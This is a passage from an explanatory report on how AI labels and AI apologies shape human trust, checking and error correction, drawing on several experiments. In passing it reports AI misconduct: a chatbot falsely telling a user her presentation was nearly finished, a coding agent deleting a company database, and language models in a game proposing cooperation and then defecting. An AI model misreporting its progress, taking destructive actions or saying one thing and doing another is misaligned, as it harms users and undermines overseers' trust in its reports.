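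The Buffalo study and Candrian and Scherer's used different descriptions, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. A serious mistake is evidence that a system is not "highly competent", but one mistake does not disprove "it learns", which is a claim about future performance. Candrian and Scherer's participants also had little to lose and then watched six good forecasts in a row, while the Buffalo participants judged an imagined AI without seeing it improve. A third or fourth misdirected invoice would probably make people doubt that a system learns too, but neither study tested repeated failures under different names.

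### Using a system without trusting it

This matters less if people keep using a system they don't trust. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025. Almost all of them used chatbots daily, and many did not consider even serious errors a reason to cut back.

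One business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had improved her life in more important ways. An American medical student received investment advice based on an invented figure. He laughed it off and said the error had not made him more cautious, since he had never trusted the AI.

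Beacock and colleagues conclude that such people weigh what they gain against the likely harm from an error, instead of granting and withdrawing trust. If so, a name that protects trust might do little to keep them as users, though it could still affect how they use the system. One participant called her chatbot an "advisor" and a "big sister" and consulted it about grief, diet and relationships. Another thought of it strictly as a tool and used it mostly for administrative work. The researchers relate this difference to how stable the two people's lives were, so the way they used the chatbot may have shaped the words they chose for it, rather than the reverse.

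The study cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited people who used chatbots every day, which excluded anyone who had given up after a bad experience. Google, which has its own chatbot, funded the work. Participants also mainly used chatbots, and an agent's mistake, such as emailing the wrong customer, may be harder to take lightly. Still, a low opinion of a system is not enough to protect someone from its mistakes. The medical student did not trust the chatbot, but he did not notice the invented figure until well into the conversation.

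### When keeping trust does harm

Candrian and Scherer present the faster recovery of trust as a benefit. It was one in their experiment, because the system gave an excellent forecast in eleven of twelve rounds and people who stopped trusting it were overreacting. But the label carried no information about how well the system performed, so it would presumably have protected trust in a bad system too.

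*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) treats appropriate reliance, rather than high trust, as the goal. According to *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people who trust an AI too much can perform worse than either they or the AI would alone.

The billing assistant shows how a small excess of trust can be costly. Suppose that the printing firm sends 1,000 invoices a month:

- Fifty go to customers whose names resemble another customer's. The assistant takes the first match and gets half of these wrong, which makes 25 errors.
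- The other 950 contain 5 errors. The assistant is therefore right 97% of the time overall.
- Checking an address takes the clerk one minute and always reveals an error.
- Putting right an invoice that went to the wrong customer takes 50 minutes.

If the clerk cannot tell which invoices are risky, checking is worth her time when more than 2% are wrong. The true figure is 3%, so she should check. But suppose the firm tells her that the assistant is an AI that learns, and she concludes after the Harlow mistake that it is now right 99% of the time. She then expects only 1% of invoices to be wrong, so checking no longer seems worthwhile. Overestimating the assistant's accuracy by two percentage points is enough to make her stop checking, and 30 invoices a month go to the wrong customer.

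| What the clerk checks | Minutes spent checking | Wrong invoices sent | Minutes putting them right | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 30 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Every invoice | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Only similar names | 50 | 5 | 250 | 300 |

If the assistant's name made the clerk suspicious of every invoice, the firm would save more than eight hours a month compared with a name that made her check nothing. If she knew when the assistant fails, the firm would save about eleven more hours. This fits the whole-system view, which predicts that people can calibrate their trust only if they know the conditions behind an error. The clerk can't learn to look out for similar names from a general label such as "tool", "agent" or "AI".

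The balance changes if the supplier fixes the search. With only 5 errors left in 1,000, checking everything would take 1,000 minutes to save 250, and a label that kept the clerk suspicious would be the harmful one. (The example assumes that trust determines how much she checks, which is a separate question from whether it changes how she feels about the software.)

The clerk might correct a mistaken belief if she saw the results. Candrian and Scherer's participants learned the right answer after every round, but she hears about a wrong address only if a customer complains. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this feedback matters. They had students discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with a language model instructed to argue for particular answers.

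In one experiment, some students talked to a model that argued for the wrong answer to each of the first four questions. For the fifth, the researchers chose a question that the student had already answered correctly and with great confidence, and the model again argued for the wrong answer. The model's answer was accepted by 21% of students who had learned the correct answer after each conversation and 48% of those who had received no feedback. Without feedback, a model that had been right four times was no more persuasive than one that had been wrong four times.

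Trust tended to be high from the first conversation and fell only when students saw evidence of mistakes. The students were undergraduates, and the model had been instructed to persuade them, so an ordinary assistant may be less convincing. An office without feedback could still have the same problem. The printing firm could reduce it by giving the clerk a monthly list of the invoices customers sent back, showing which names the assistant had confused.

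## Apologies and explanations after an error

Many AI systems apologize when told of a mistake, and some also give a cause. An apology has an internal attribution if it gives the system itself as the cause, and an external attribution if it gives something else. The designers of these messages therefore influence what users blame and whether they keep trusting the system. Researchers use the term "trust repair" for both the recovery of trust after an error and the messages and acts meant to bring it about.

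### One message in four versions

Suppose the billing assistant has to tell the clerk about the error with the Harlow invoice. Its supplier could give it a human-like or a machine-like voice, and with either one the assistant could accept the blame or blame someone or something else.

| | Internal attribution | External attribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-like voice** | "I'm sorry. I sent the Harlow & Sons invoice to Harlow Ltd because I took the first match. That was my mistake." | "I'm sorry. I sent the Harlow & Sons invoice to Harlow Ltd, partly because your customer list has two very similar names." |
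| **Machine-like voice** | "Apologies. The algorithm sent the Harlow & Sons invoice to Harlow Ltd because it took the first match. The algorithm was at fault." | "Apologies. The algorithm sent the Harlow & Sons invoice to Harlow Ltd, partly because the customer list has two very similar names." |

All four messages are accurate.

*How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* (Kim and Song, 2021) varied both the agent's voice and its attribution of blame in an experiment with 193 people. Participants made 40 investment choices in a stock market game, in five rounds of eight, with advice from an AI agent. Over the rounds, the agent gained their trust, damaged it and then apologised. The human-like agent had a picture of a person and called itself "I", while the machine-like one had a picture of a computer and called itself an algorithm. The agent accepted full responsibility in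 the internal apology but only part of it in the external one, where it attributed the rest to something like an abnormality in its environment.

The human-like agent regained trust better when it blamed itself for the error, while the machine-like agent regained trust better when it blamed an outside cause. On this evidence, the supplier should choose one of these two combinations.

Mahmood, Fung and colleagues (2022) discuss a possible reason in *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*. People may assume that a machine's competence is fixed, but expect something that behaves like a person to adapt. If so, they would see the cause of a machine's error as more stable, in Weiner's sense. They would then take an admission of fault from a human-like agent as a sign that it will do better, but the same admission from an algorithm as a sign that the fault is permanent.

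### Whether people think the system can improve

Kim and Song's second study, *I Believe AI Can Learn from the Error. Or Can It Not?* (2023), directly examined how trust differs when people believe AI can improve and when they believe its ability is fixed. Its 150 participants played another game of 40 investment decisions. Trust fell less when people believed AI could improve, and also when the agent blamed something external. It recovered most strongly when people believed the agent's ability was fixed and the agent blamed something external.

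This fits the explanation above. If an agent cannot improve, only an external cause gives people a reason to expect better advice next time. But a strong recovery does not necessarily mean high trust, because the people who thought AI could not improve had also lost more trust.

Reminding people that an AI can learn may also help after an error. *Falling out with AI-buddies* (2025) compares people who treat an AI as a partner with people who treat it as a servant. After a failure, those who treated it as a partner felt less capable and were less inclined to use the AI again, but reminding them that it could learn reduced these effects. Candrian and Scherer found that calling a system "AI" had a similar benefit without any apology. Both the reminder and the label are misleading if the system does not learn from its mistakes.

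Turel and Cui also found an advantage for external attribution, in *Apologizing artificial intelligence*. According to an online summary of the paper, participants estimated weights or rated attractiveness with advice from an AI or a human expert. The adviser was accurate at first, then made a large error. A simple apology from the AI did not restore people's reliance on its advice or their confidence in it. In the weight task, people returned to the AI's advice more readily if it blamed the information fed into it than if it blamed its own limitations. What the AI blamed had no reliable effect on reliance in the attractiveness task, or on confidence in either task. The recommendation to blame something outside the system therefore applies to AI without human traits, on tasks with a right answer.

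### Experiments in which taking the blame worked better

Mahmood and colleagues got a different result with an error much like the Harlow one. Their 37 participants each used five voice assistants in a simulated online shop, and each assistant confused two things with the same name, such as a hair bow and an archery bow. After the participant reported the error, the assistant found the right item on its second attempt. One assistant said nothing more. The other four apologised, either seriously or jokingly, and either took the blame or shifted it to their engineers.

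The serious apology that accepted blame made the best impression. On a five-point scale, participants rated that assistant 4.3 for likeability, compared with 3.8 for the one that did not apologise and 3.6 for the one that apologised seriously but blamed its engineers. They were also less willing to use this last assistant (3.2) than the one that did not apologise (3.8).

Accepting blame mainly made people like the assistant more. It did not reliably make them more willing to use it than no apology did. The sample was small and consisted mainly of women in their late teens and early twenties. The messages also differed in more than blame. An assistant that took the blame explained that the shop had several items for that keyword, which participants had just seen. An assistant that shifted the blame said that the engineering team must have made an error in the previous night's update. Participants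 may have disliked that message because they didn't believe it.

A larger experiment found the opposite of Kim and Song's pattern. Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, asked 512 people in China to imagine consulting an AI doctor about fish oil supplements. The AI's advice conflicted with what they already knew, and it then either admitted retrieving inaccurate information or said the user had not provided enough information. Participants saw either a doctor with human-like features or an ordinary ChatGPT window.

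In the ordinary window, taking the blame led to more trust than blaming the user (4.0 versus 3.5 on a seven-point scale). With the human-like doctor, trust was about the same either way (4.0 and 4.1). Chen and colleagues suggest that people expect a technical tool to be responsible and to correct itself, but are more willing to forgive something that resembles a person. This explanation is plausible, but so was the opposite explanation for Kim and Song's results, and neither study measured enough to decide between them.

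No version of the apology came close to restoring trust to its original level. Average trust was 5.3 before the error, 3.2 after it and 3.9 after the apology, so participants regained about a third of what they had lost. Every participant received some form of apology, so part of this recovery may have come from the doctor's further advice rather than the apology.

### What counts as outside the system

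These experiments seem to ask the same question, but their external messages blamed quite different things.

| Study | Internal message blamed | External message blamed | Which worked better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Song | The agent | In part, something like an abnormality in the environment | Internal for a human-like agent, external for a machine-like one |
| Turel and Cui | Features that the tool does not yet support | Gaps in the information fed into the AI | External, in the weight task |
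| Mahmood and colleagues | The assistant's confusion over a word | The engineers who updated it | Internal |
| Chen and colleagues | Inaccurate information that the system retrieved | The user, for saying too little | Internal in a plain window, neither with a human-like doctor |

External attribution mostly did well when it blamed circumstances and badly when it blamed a person. An investor can accept that the market behaved strangely, but a patient told that she made the mistake has reason to be annoyed. Four studies with different tasks and voices cannot establish this pattern, though it would explain more of the results than voice alone.

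The boundary of "the system" is also unclear. Gaps in an AI's training data are external to the software in one sense, but the developer usually chose the data. A customer may see the assistant and its engineers as the same company. The external message about the Harlow invoice, "Your customer list has two very similar names", also sounds like a remark about circumstances, but the clerk may hear it as an accusation if she keeps the list.

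A message that blames the user can still earn trust if it is warm enough. In the fish oil experiment, some participants received detailed information after the error, and others received warm reassurance from a doctor that called them "dear friend". When the doctor blamed the user, reassurance produced more trust than information did (4.0 versus 3.5). When it blamed itself, the type of message made no difference. Of all eight groups, the one with a human-like doctor that blamed the user and warmly reassured them had the highest average trust, 4.4, though it had only 64 members, so its exact rank means little. The result is still worrying, because a supplier that tested messages only for trust might choose one that tells customers the mistake was theirs.

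### Regret, explanations and promises

An apology can assign fault, express regret, explain what happened or promise to do better, and researchers have tried to separate their effects.

In *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (2021), participants went on a mission in a game resembling a first-person shooter, with an artificial teammate that failed to notice an approaching enemy. The teammate then expressed regret, explained the failure, did both or did neither. Trust recovered significantly only if the teammate expressed regret, and recovered more if it also explained the failure.

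Repair messages may also change what people think of a system's character without changing what they think of its competence. Esterwood and Robert (2021), in *Do You Still Trust Me?*, had 164 people work with a virtual robot that picked boxes for a conveyor belt and chose the wrong one three times out of ten. After each mistake, the robot used one of four strategies:

- *Apology*: it was sorry that it got the wrong box.
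- *Denial*: it had picked the correct box, so something else must have gone wrong.
- *Explanation*: it could see that the serial number was wrong.
- *Promise*: it would do better next time and get the right box.

Participants who heard promises gave the robot the highest ratings for benevolence, or concern for the person it works with. Those who heard explanations gave it the highest ratings for integrity, or honesty, clearly higher than those who heard denials. Ratings of the robot's ability did not reliably differ between the strategies, which makes sense because it made the same three mistakes in every condition. The high benevolence ratings for promises are harder to explain, since the robot had broken its promise twice by the end. The results are preliminary. Each group had about 20 people, and no group had a robot that stayed silent, so the study can rank the messages but cannot show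 that any of them was better than saying nothing.

The best kind of apology seems to depend on the mistake. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a user catches a chatbot's error, and asked them to choose between two apologies at a time. A rote apology consisted of "I'm sorry" and the corrected answer. An explanatory one also gave a cause, and an empathic one also acknowledged the harm.

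| The chatbot's error | What participants preferred |
|---|---|
| It gives the wrong time for a reservation | The explanatory apology, then the empathic one, then the rote one |
| It suggests nursing or teaching to a woman who likes problem-solving | The empathic apology over both others |
| It cites an article that does not exist | No reliable preference |

People who chose an explanatory apology most often said they appreciated the explanation. However, about 12% of those who rejected one said it made excuses or shifted the blame. This was a particular problem with the career advice, where the chatbot mentioned stereotypes in its training data. Ashktorab and colleagues conclude that an explanation for a moral mistake also has to accept responsibility clearly. Among people who chose a short, rote apology, 61% praised it for being direct.

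The study measured which message people liked, but not whether they trusted or used the chatbot afterwards. Alice was also satisfied in all three versions, because the correction was the same. Outside an experiment, a chatbot that apologises well for inventing a reference may then invent another.

### Does an apology draw responsibility to the machine?

A system that says "my mistake" directly supports agent wording. Kureha (2023), in *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies*, sets out an argument that such apologies are wrong because they may lead people to hold the robot responsible when responsibility lies elsewhere. The tool view's worry about verbs is similar, but an apology encourages this attribution more strongly than a verb does because it openly accepts fault.

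There is some evidence that people shift responsibility from humans to an AI after it apologises. *AI: "It's My Fault" or "It's Not My Fault"?* (Liao, 2026), a master's thesis, studied errors by an AI in a team with humans. In all four conditions the AI apologised, and participants then held it more responsible than before and its human teammates less responsible. Because every condition included an apology, the experiment cannot show how far opinions would have shifted if the AI had said nothing.

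The effect of the attribution also depended on how much power the AI had over the team's decision. People held a powerful AI more responsible when it blamed itself, but held an AI with little power more responsible when it blamed something else. Trust stayed higher when the AI blamed itself than when it blamed something else, though it did not return to its level before the error. An AI that accepts blame may therefore be convenient for its supplier, because it protects trust in the product and may also draw responsibility away from people. Anyone who wants the people who set up a system to answer for it has reason to be careful with such messages.

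### The objection that a machine's apology is empty

*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) argues that a chatbot cannot really apologise. The paper starts from the philosopher Nick Smith's account of a full, or "categorical", apology. Among other things, the person apologising gets the facts right, accepts responsibility, treats the victim as someone who matters morally, feels sorrow and undertakes not to do it again. At the other extreme is the rote apology, such as a bank's recorded message about the delay in answering a call. The paper holds that a chatbot's apology, however elaborate, is at most a rote one.

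Magnus and colleagues argue partly from language, saying that an apology is an act, not just a report of fact, and requires an attitude towards one's own conduct. A chatbot writes "I'm sorry" because its training text is full of people saying it. Their moral argument is that accepting an apology presupposes that the other party is accountable and can make a credible commitment to change. Chatbots may keep no record of a conversation once the user closes it, and they tend to apologise whenever someone complains, whether or not they were wrong. Even if a chatbot does better after an apology, Magnus and colleagues say, this doesn't show that the apology expressed a decision to improve.

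Magnus and colleagues consider the reply that users can pretend a chatbot is sorry. Some philosophers think that a chatbot cannot literally assert anything, but that it is useful to pretend it can, just as people can find a star by looking near Orion's belt without believing in the hunter Orion. If a chatbot is reliable, people who treat its output as testimony learn something about the world. Magnus and colleagues answer that pretending a chatbot is sorry has no such benefit, because the user learns only about an imaginary speaker.

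The trust experiments show that people respond to apologies from machines, but people can also respond to empty words, so the experiments do not refute this objection. If anything, the robot that kept promising to pick the right box strengthens it.

But Magnus and colleagues accept that a better chatbot's apologies could be informative. It might express more regret for worse mistakes, decline to apologise when it had been right, or credibly signal that it would avoid similar errors. They would still deny that it felt remorse or took responsibility. In practice, the printing firm needs to know whether an apology predicts what the system does next, and researchers can test that without settling whether a machine can be sincere.

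### Do AI agents act on their apologies?

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with four language models in *From Apology to Action*. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, each player gets 2 penalty points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets none and the other gets 10. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if both defect.

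Two copies of the same model played each game. The researchers told both copies how the previous round had supposedly gone, and each copy decided whether to apologise and wrote a short message. The copies then read each other's messages and chose their next moves. The table shows how often a model cooperated on its next move, across the experiments in which apologising carried no penalty.

| Model | It alone had defected, and it apologised | Both had defected, and it apologised | Both had defected, and it did not apologise |
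|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 79% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 100% | Almost always apologised |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 99% | Almost always apologised |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 49% | 94% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised after defecting and almost always cooperated next, so their apologies were dependable but added little information. Claude's apologies helped to predict its behaviour. When it alone had defected, it cooperated 73% of the time after an apology and 41% of the time without one. Mistral's apologies were misleading after both players had defected, since it was much more likely to cooperate if it had not apologised.

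Mistral nearly always apologised even when it had cooperated and its opponent had defected, and it then cooperated only about a fifth of the time. In one exchange after defecting, Claude proposed that both players cooperate, then defected again while its opponent cooperated. Ufeoshi and colleagues warn against reading such cases as deliberate deception, because a model may instead misdescribe the options or choose inconsistently.

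Human apologies tend to seem more sincere when the person apologising gives something up, so a second experiment let a model take on some of its opponent's penalty points. This offer was not a reliable sign of sincerity either. When it alone had defected, GPT-5.5 offered compensation in 29 of 30 games and cooperated after every offer. Mistral offered it in all 30 but then cooperated in only 18. Claude offered it in 14, and both players then cooperated in 3 of those, compared with 9 of the 16 games in which it apologised without offering compensation.

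The models chose when to apologise, so these figures do not show that apologising changed their behaviour. Defecting in a game is also a choice, while the Harlow invoice was an error. A model that says "let's cooperate" can do so on its next move, but the billing assistant may be unable to "be more careful" until somebody changes its instructions, data or software. An agent can also apologise fluently for damage it cannot undo, as the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database did.

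### Messages that help the user fix the error

The apology experiments mostly measured trust, liking or preference, and some measured whether people followed the system's later advice. They did not test whether a message helped anyone prevent the next error. In several, nothing was left to fix because the assistant had already found the right bow or the chatbot had given Alice the right time.

A message that restores trust might even hinder correction. Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Normality*, argue that minor errors seem more normal from a human-like conversational agent because people expect humans to err. Users then make less effort to find the cause and are less likely to react badly. Two experiments generally supported this account. They concerned how human the agent seemed, not apologies, but a warm apology in a human voice could plausibly have the same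 effect, leaving the user satisfied and the fault uncorrected.

The table sorts the assistant's possible sentences by what each one does, which makes the difference clearer. Its last column is a judgement about the invoice case, not an experimental result.

| What the assistant might say | Effect on trust | What the clerk can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry for the trouble." | Regret was necessary for recovery in the shooter game | Nothing |
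| "That was my mistake." | Helped in some studies and hurt in others | Look at the assistant first, without knowing what to change |
| "I'll do better next time." | Made a robot seem more caring, even after it broke its word | Nothing, unless somebody has changed something |
| "When two names are similar, the search takes the first match." | Explanations often help, but can sound like excuses | Check invoices to customers with similar names |
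| "Nobody has changed this yet. Another 49 invoices this month are at risk." | Untested, and might well lower it | Check those 49 before they go out, and ask the supplier for a fix |

The last sentence is the most useful, but a supplier that judged its messages only by their effect on trust would probably leave it out. Lower trust would be appropriate if it applied only to invoices with similar names, of which the firm in the earlier example sends 50 a month. It would also be appropriate for references from the chatbot that invented an article. The chatbot's explanatory apology admitted that it answers from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time, which is a good reason to look up every reference it gives. Participants did not reliably prefer that apology to a simple "I'm sorry".

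The two kinds of message can also come from different senders. The assistant can give the clerk the facts about the search and the invoices still at risk, with or without an expression of regret. Harlow & Sons, whose prices a competitor has now seen, should hear from the owner of the printing firm, because the owner can switch the confirmation step back on and be held to a promise to keep it on.

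## Does the label change whether people catch and correct errors?

The tool view predicts that people check a tool's output more carefully because they regard it as their own work. Wiles and colleagues tested this by asking managers to find mistakes in documents attributed to an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. On average, the stated author made no detectable difference to how well managers did. Managers whose firms already list AI agents on an organisational chart did worse when told the author was an "AI employee", but the evidence for this is weaker than most news coverage suggests.

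Noticing a mistake and correcting it are separate steps. The clerk at the printing firm might overlook a wrong address, or she might see it and assume the assistant had a reason for choosing it. Wiles and colleagues mainly tested whether people notice mistakes. An experiment with Greek teachers compared an AI with a human and tested whether people correct a mistake that is plainly visible.

### The same documents from three authors

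Wiles and colleagues invited the 1,261 managers from their survey back about a week later for the experiment. Of these, 857 took part, and the researchers analysed the 813 who passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Human resources managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budgets. A random draw decided which of three introductions they read:

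- *AI tool*: the manager drafted the documents using an AI tool, which he or she had recently started to use.
- *AI employee*: ALEX-3, an AI employee, drafted the documents. It joined the manager's team six months ago as a direct report and appears on the department's organisational chart.
- *Human employee*: Alex, a recent hire, drafted the documents. Alex also joined the team six months ago and appears on the chart.

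These introductions differ in more than the label. The tool is new, while ALEX-3 has been on the team for six months, so a manager could assume that somebody would have noticed if its work were poor. The manager is also the author only in the first version. This difference in authorship is close to the difference between tool and agent wording, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of authorship from the effect of the six months.

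The researchers scored each review with F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors) and recall (the share of the planted errors that the manager flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A manager cannot get a good F1 score by flagging everything. Suppose the documents contain 20 errors, and a manager flags 10 passages, of which 8 are real errors. Precision is 8/10, or 0.8, and recall is 8/20, or 0.4, which gives an F1 of 0.53. Another manager who flags 100 passages and catches all 20 errors has perfect recall but a precision of only 0.2, which gives an F1 of 0.33.

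After the review, managers could ask for someone else to check the documents too. Nearly all did when it did not affect their reward, so the researchers asked again with reward tickets at stake. Managers who requested another review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Those who did not ask kept the tickets they had. This rewarded managers for judging their own work honestly, and the share who asked fell to 46% in the AI tool group.

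Finally, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, the organisation's leadership and anyone else.

### No detectable difference on average

The table compares the AI employee group with the AI tool group, first for all managers and then for those whose firms list AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart.

| Measure | All managers, "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" | Managers with AI on the chart, "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
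|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | 0.48 | −0.003 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Asked for another review, with tickets at stake | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability the manager accepted | 59 | −1.5 | 51 | −9 |
| Accountability assigned to the AI | 14 | +3 | 19 | +8 |

The detailed figures come from a March 2026 draft that the researchers marked as preliminary. They published a new version in July, subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*. According to HCAMag, the new version still reports that accuracy fell by 16% among managers with AI on the chart, and that the label barely mattered for most of the others.

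Across all managers, none of the changes was statistically significant at the 5% level. A rough 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a drop of 0.04 to a rise of 0.03, so the label is unlikely to have had a large average effect on accuracy in either direction. This estimate covers the 713 managers whose reviews the researchers could score.

Managers' average accuracy was almost identical whether they thought they were checking the work of a "human employee" or an "AI tool".

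The average effect may be small partly because some managers paid little attention to the introduction, which would have limited the label's influence on them. When asked afterwards who had drafted the documents, 76% of the AI tool group answered correctly, compared with 89% of the AI employee group.

### Managers whose firms list AI agents

Of the managers surveyed, 23% worked at organisations that list AI agents on a chart. If they returned for the experiment at the same rate as the other managers, the analysis includes roughly 190 of them, or a little over 60 for each introduction.

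In this subgroup, the "AI employee" label lowered accuracy from 0.44 to about 0.37. Managers who thought ALEX-3 had written the documents caught about 30% of the planted errors, compared with 37% for those who thought a tool had helped them. The ALEX-3 group also asked for another review much more often and took less of the accountability.

This result could be due to chance, because researchers who look at enough subgroups will usually find an effect in one of them even when the experiment finds nothing overall. The draft describes the outcomes, but not the split by organisational chart, as chosen and registered in advance. Its graphs also use 90% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% intervals and so make effects look more certain.

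The tables in the draft allow a stricter test, which compares the label's effect on this subgroup with its effect on other managers. The evidence of a difference is strong for requests for review (p of about 0.004), moderate for accuracy (0.03), and weaker for the accountability that managers accepted (0.06) or assigned to the AI (0.08). Wiles and colleagues also split the managers by daily AI use, by firm size, and by whether they worked in the technology industry, and none of these splits produced the same pattern. That makes a chance result less likely, though a second experiment with more of these managers would be much better evidence.

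If the effect is real, the introduction caused it, because the researchers assigned introductions at random in this subgroup too. But firms chose whether to put AI on their charts, so something else about these firms or managers could explain why the label mattered to them. These managers were less senior on average, and 31% worked at firms with more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17% of the others. Their firms were more likely to present AI as a teammate (51% versus 24%), but also as a tool (76% versus 56%). Wiles and colleagues think the label works only where people take the idea of an AI employee seriously. That is plausible, but junior managers might also be quicker to accept work that the organisation seems to have approved. The draft does not test for a difference by seniority.

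The comparison with a human employee adds less than it appears to. Wiles and colleagues repeated their analysis with the human employee group as the baseline and concluded that managers treat an AI employee differently from a human one. The key numbers are the same in both analyses to the last decimal place. The statistical model assumes that having AI on the chart makes the same difference to managers in the tool and human groups, so changing the baseline only restates the first result.

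### How a subgroup became the headline

Three of the four researchers also wrote about the experiment in a *Harvard Business Review* article, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026). A summary of the article says that managers identified 18% fewer errors when the AI was presented as an employee, accepted 9 points less accountability and assigned 8 points more to the AI. The summary attributes these figures to a study of more than 1,200 managers, and mentions neither the subgroup nor the lack of an average effect. The accountability figures match those for managers with AI on the chart. The 18% figure is not in the March draft, but it is close to the 19% drop in the share of errors that the subgroup caught.

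Other accounts repeated the general claim. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, cited the 18% as evidence that a name matters a lot. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also wrote that the AI employee group worried more about losing their jobs, although the experiment in the March draft found no such effect. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* (2026) added that managers were much more diligent when overseeing humans, but this was not true of the full sample.

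Some journalists did report that the stated author made little difference on average, including Krass in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* and The Star in *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), a reprint from *The New York Times*. The experiment gives most firms no reason to expect that they would catch more errors if they stopped calling their AI an employee, though a reader of the *Harvard Business Review* summary might expect this of almost any firm.

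### When the mistake is in plain sight

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to decide what mark one student's exercise in their own subject deserved. The exercise already had a mark of 5 out of 10, and a list showed which of its five answers were right.

The researchers randomly varied whether the mark came from a colleague or an AI grading system, and whether it was too harsh or too lenient. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were right, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was right.

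The outcome was the difference between the teacher's mark and the fair mark. If the fair mark was 8, a teacher who left the harsh mark at 5 was off by 3 points, and one who raised it to 7 was off by 1.

| Mark already given | Fair mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 |

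With marks out of ten, the unfairness remaining after a harsh mark was 0.30 points (22%) larger when the mark came from the AI. This estimate adjusts for the teachers' subject, county, experience and other characteristics. Without the adjustment, the difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%.

The label had no significant effect on lenient marks, but the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% interval, from −0.63 to +0.41, does not rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, when Goulas and colleagues analysed all the teachers together, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

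The title of Monash University's press release, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is too broad, because the teachers deferred more to an AI than to a colleague only when the mark was unfairly low. In Monash University's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says that the team wanted to test the usual reassurance, "don’t worry, a human will check the AI’s work". The results give reason to doubt that reassurance even when teachers thought a colleague had given the mark. Those teachers had the right and wrong answers listed in front of them, but they still left an average gap of 1.38 points, nearly half the 3-point gap that would have remained if every teacher had left the harsh mark alone.

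This experiment compared an AI with a human, and did not test whether teachers would overrule an "AI tool" more readily than an "AI employee". It also measured something different from the experiment with managers, who had four minutes for each budget and could easily miss an error, whereas the teachers hardly needed to look for one. Goulas and colleagues accept that their design measures reluctance to overrule the AI, rather than how well teachers would find errors in ordinary marking, when they may be tired or pressed for time.

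The teachers deferred to the AI even though they were, on average, slightly unwilling to let AI mark students' work (−1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5). The label's effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, although some of the differences between these groups and other teachers were uncertain. Schools therefore shouldn't assume that the teachers most confident with technology will be the best at checking the AI's marks.

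### Why people might check less

Wiles's preferred explanation is that managers feel less responsible for mistakes when the AI is presented as an employee. In the *New York Times* article that The Star reprinted, she said that people who manage humans tend to think "if someone on my team makes a mistake, that’s on me", and that they seem to feel the same about a tool. Krass quotes a manager whose firm has an agent called Kevin, and where people ask why Kevin made a mistake when something goes wrong.

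The accountability ratings only partly support this explanation. In the subgroup, the label lowered both accuracy and the accountability that managers accepted. But managers gave these ratings after the review, so some who had done it carelessly may have been looking for an excuse. And in firms with up to 1,000 employees, the "AI employee" label moved about 5.5 points of accountability to the AI, one of the clearer effects in the draft, yet accuracy did not fall. This is also a subgroup result and needs the same caution, but it suggests that people can hold an AI more accountable and still check its work just as well.

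Managers also don't seem to accept more accountability for a human's work than for an AI's. They took an average of 56 points of accountability for documents by the human employee and 58 for those by the AI employee, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* found that people took more responsibility when working with an AI than with a human colleague.

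Another explanation is that people assume the system is competent, though some results count against this. Wiles told HCAMag that managers tend to think their organisation would not have given them a bad AI employee, and the six months that ALEX-3 had spent on the team may have encouraged this belief. But Wiles also said, "It’s not that they necessarily think it’s so good". The "AI employee" label did not make managers more confident in signing off the documents, and managers with AI on the chart asked for more outside review, which would be odd if they thought the work was good.

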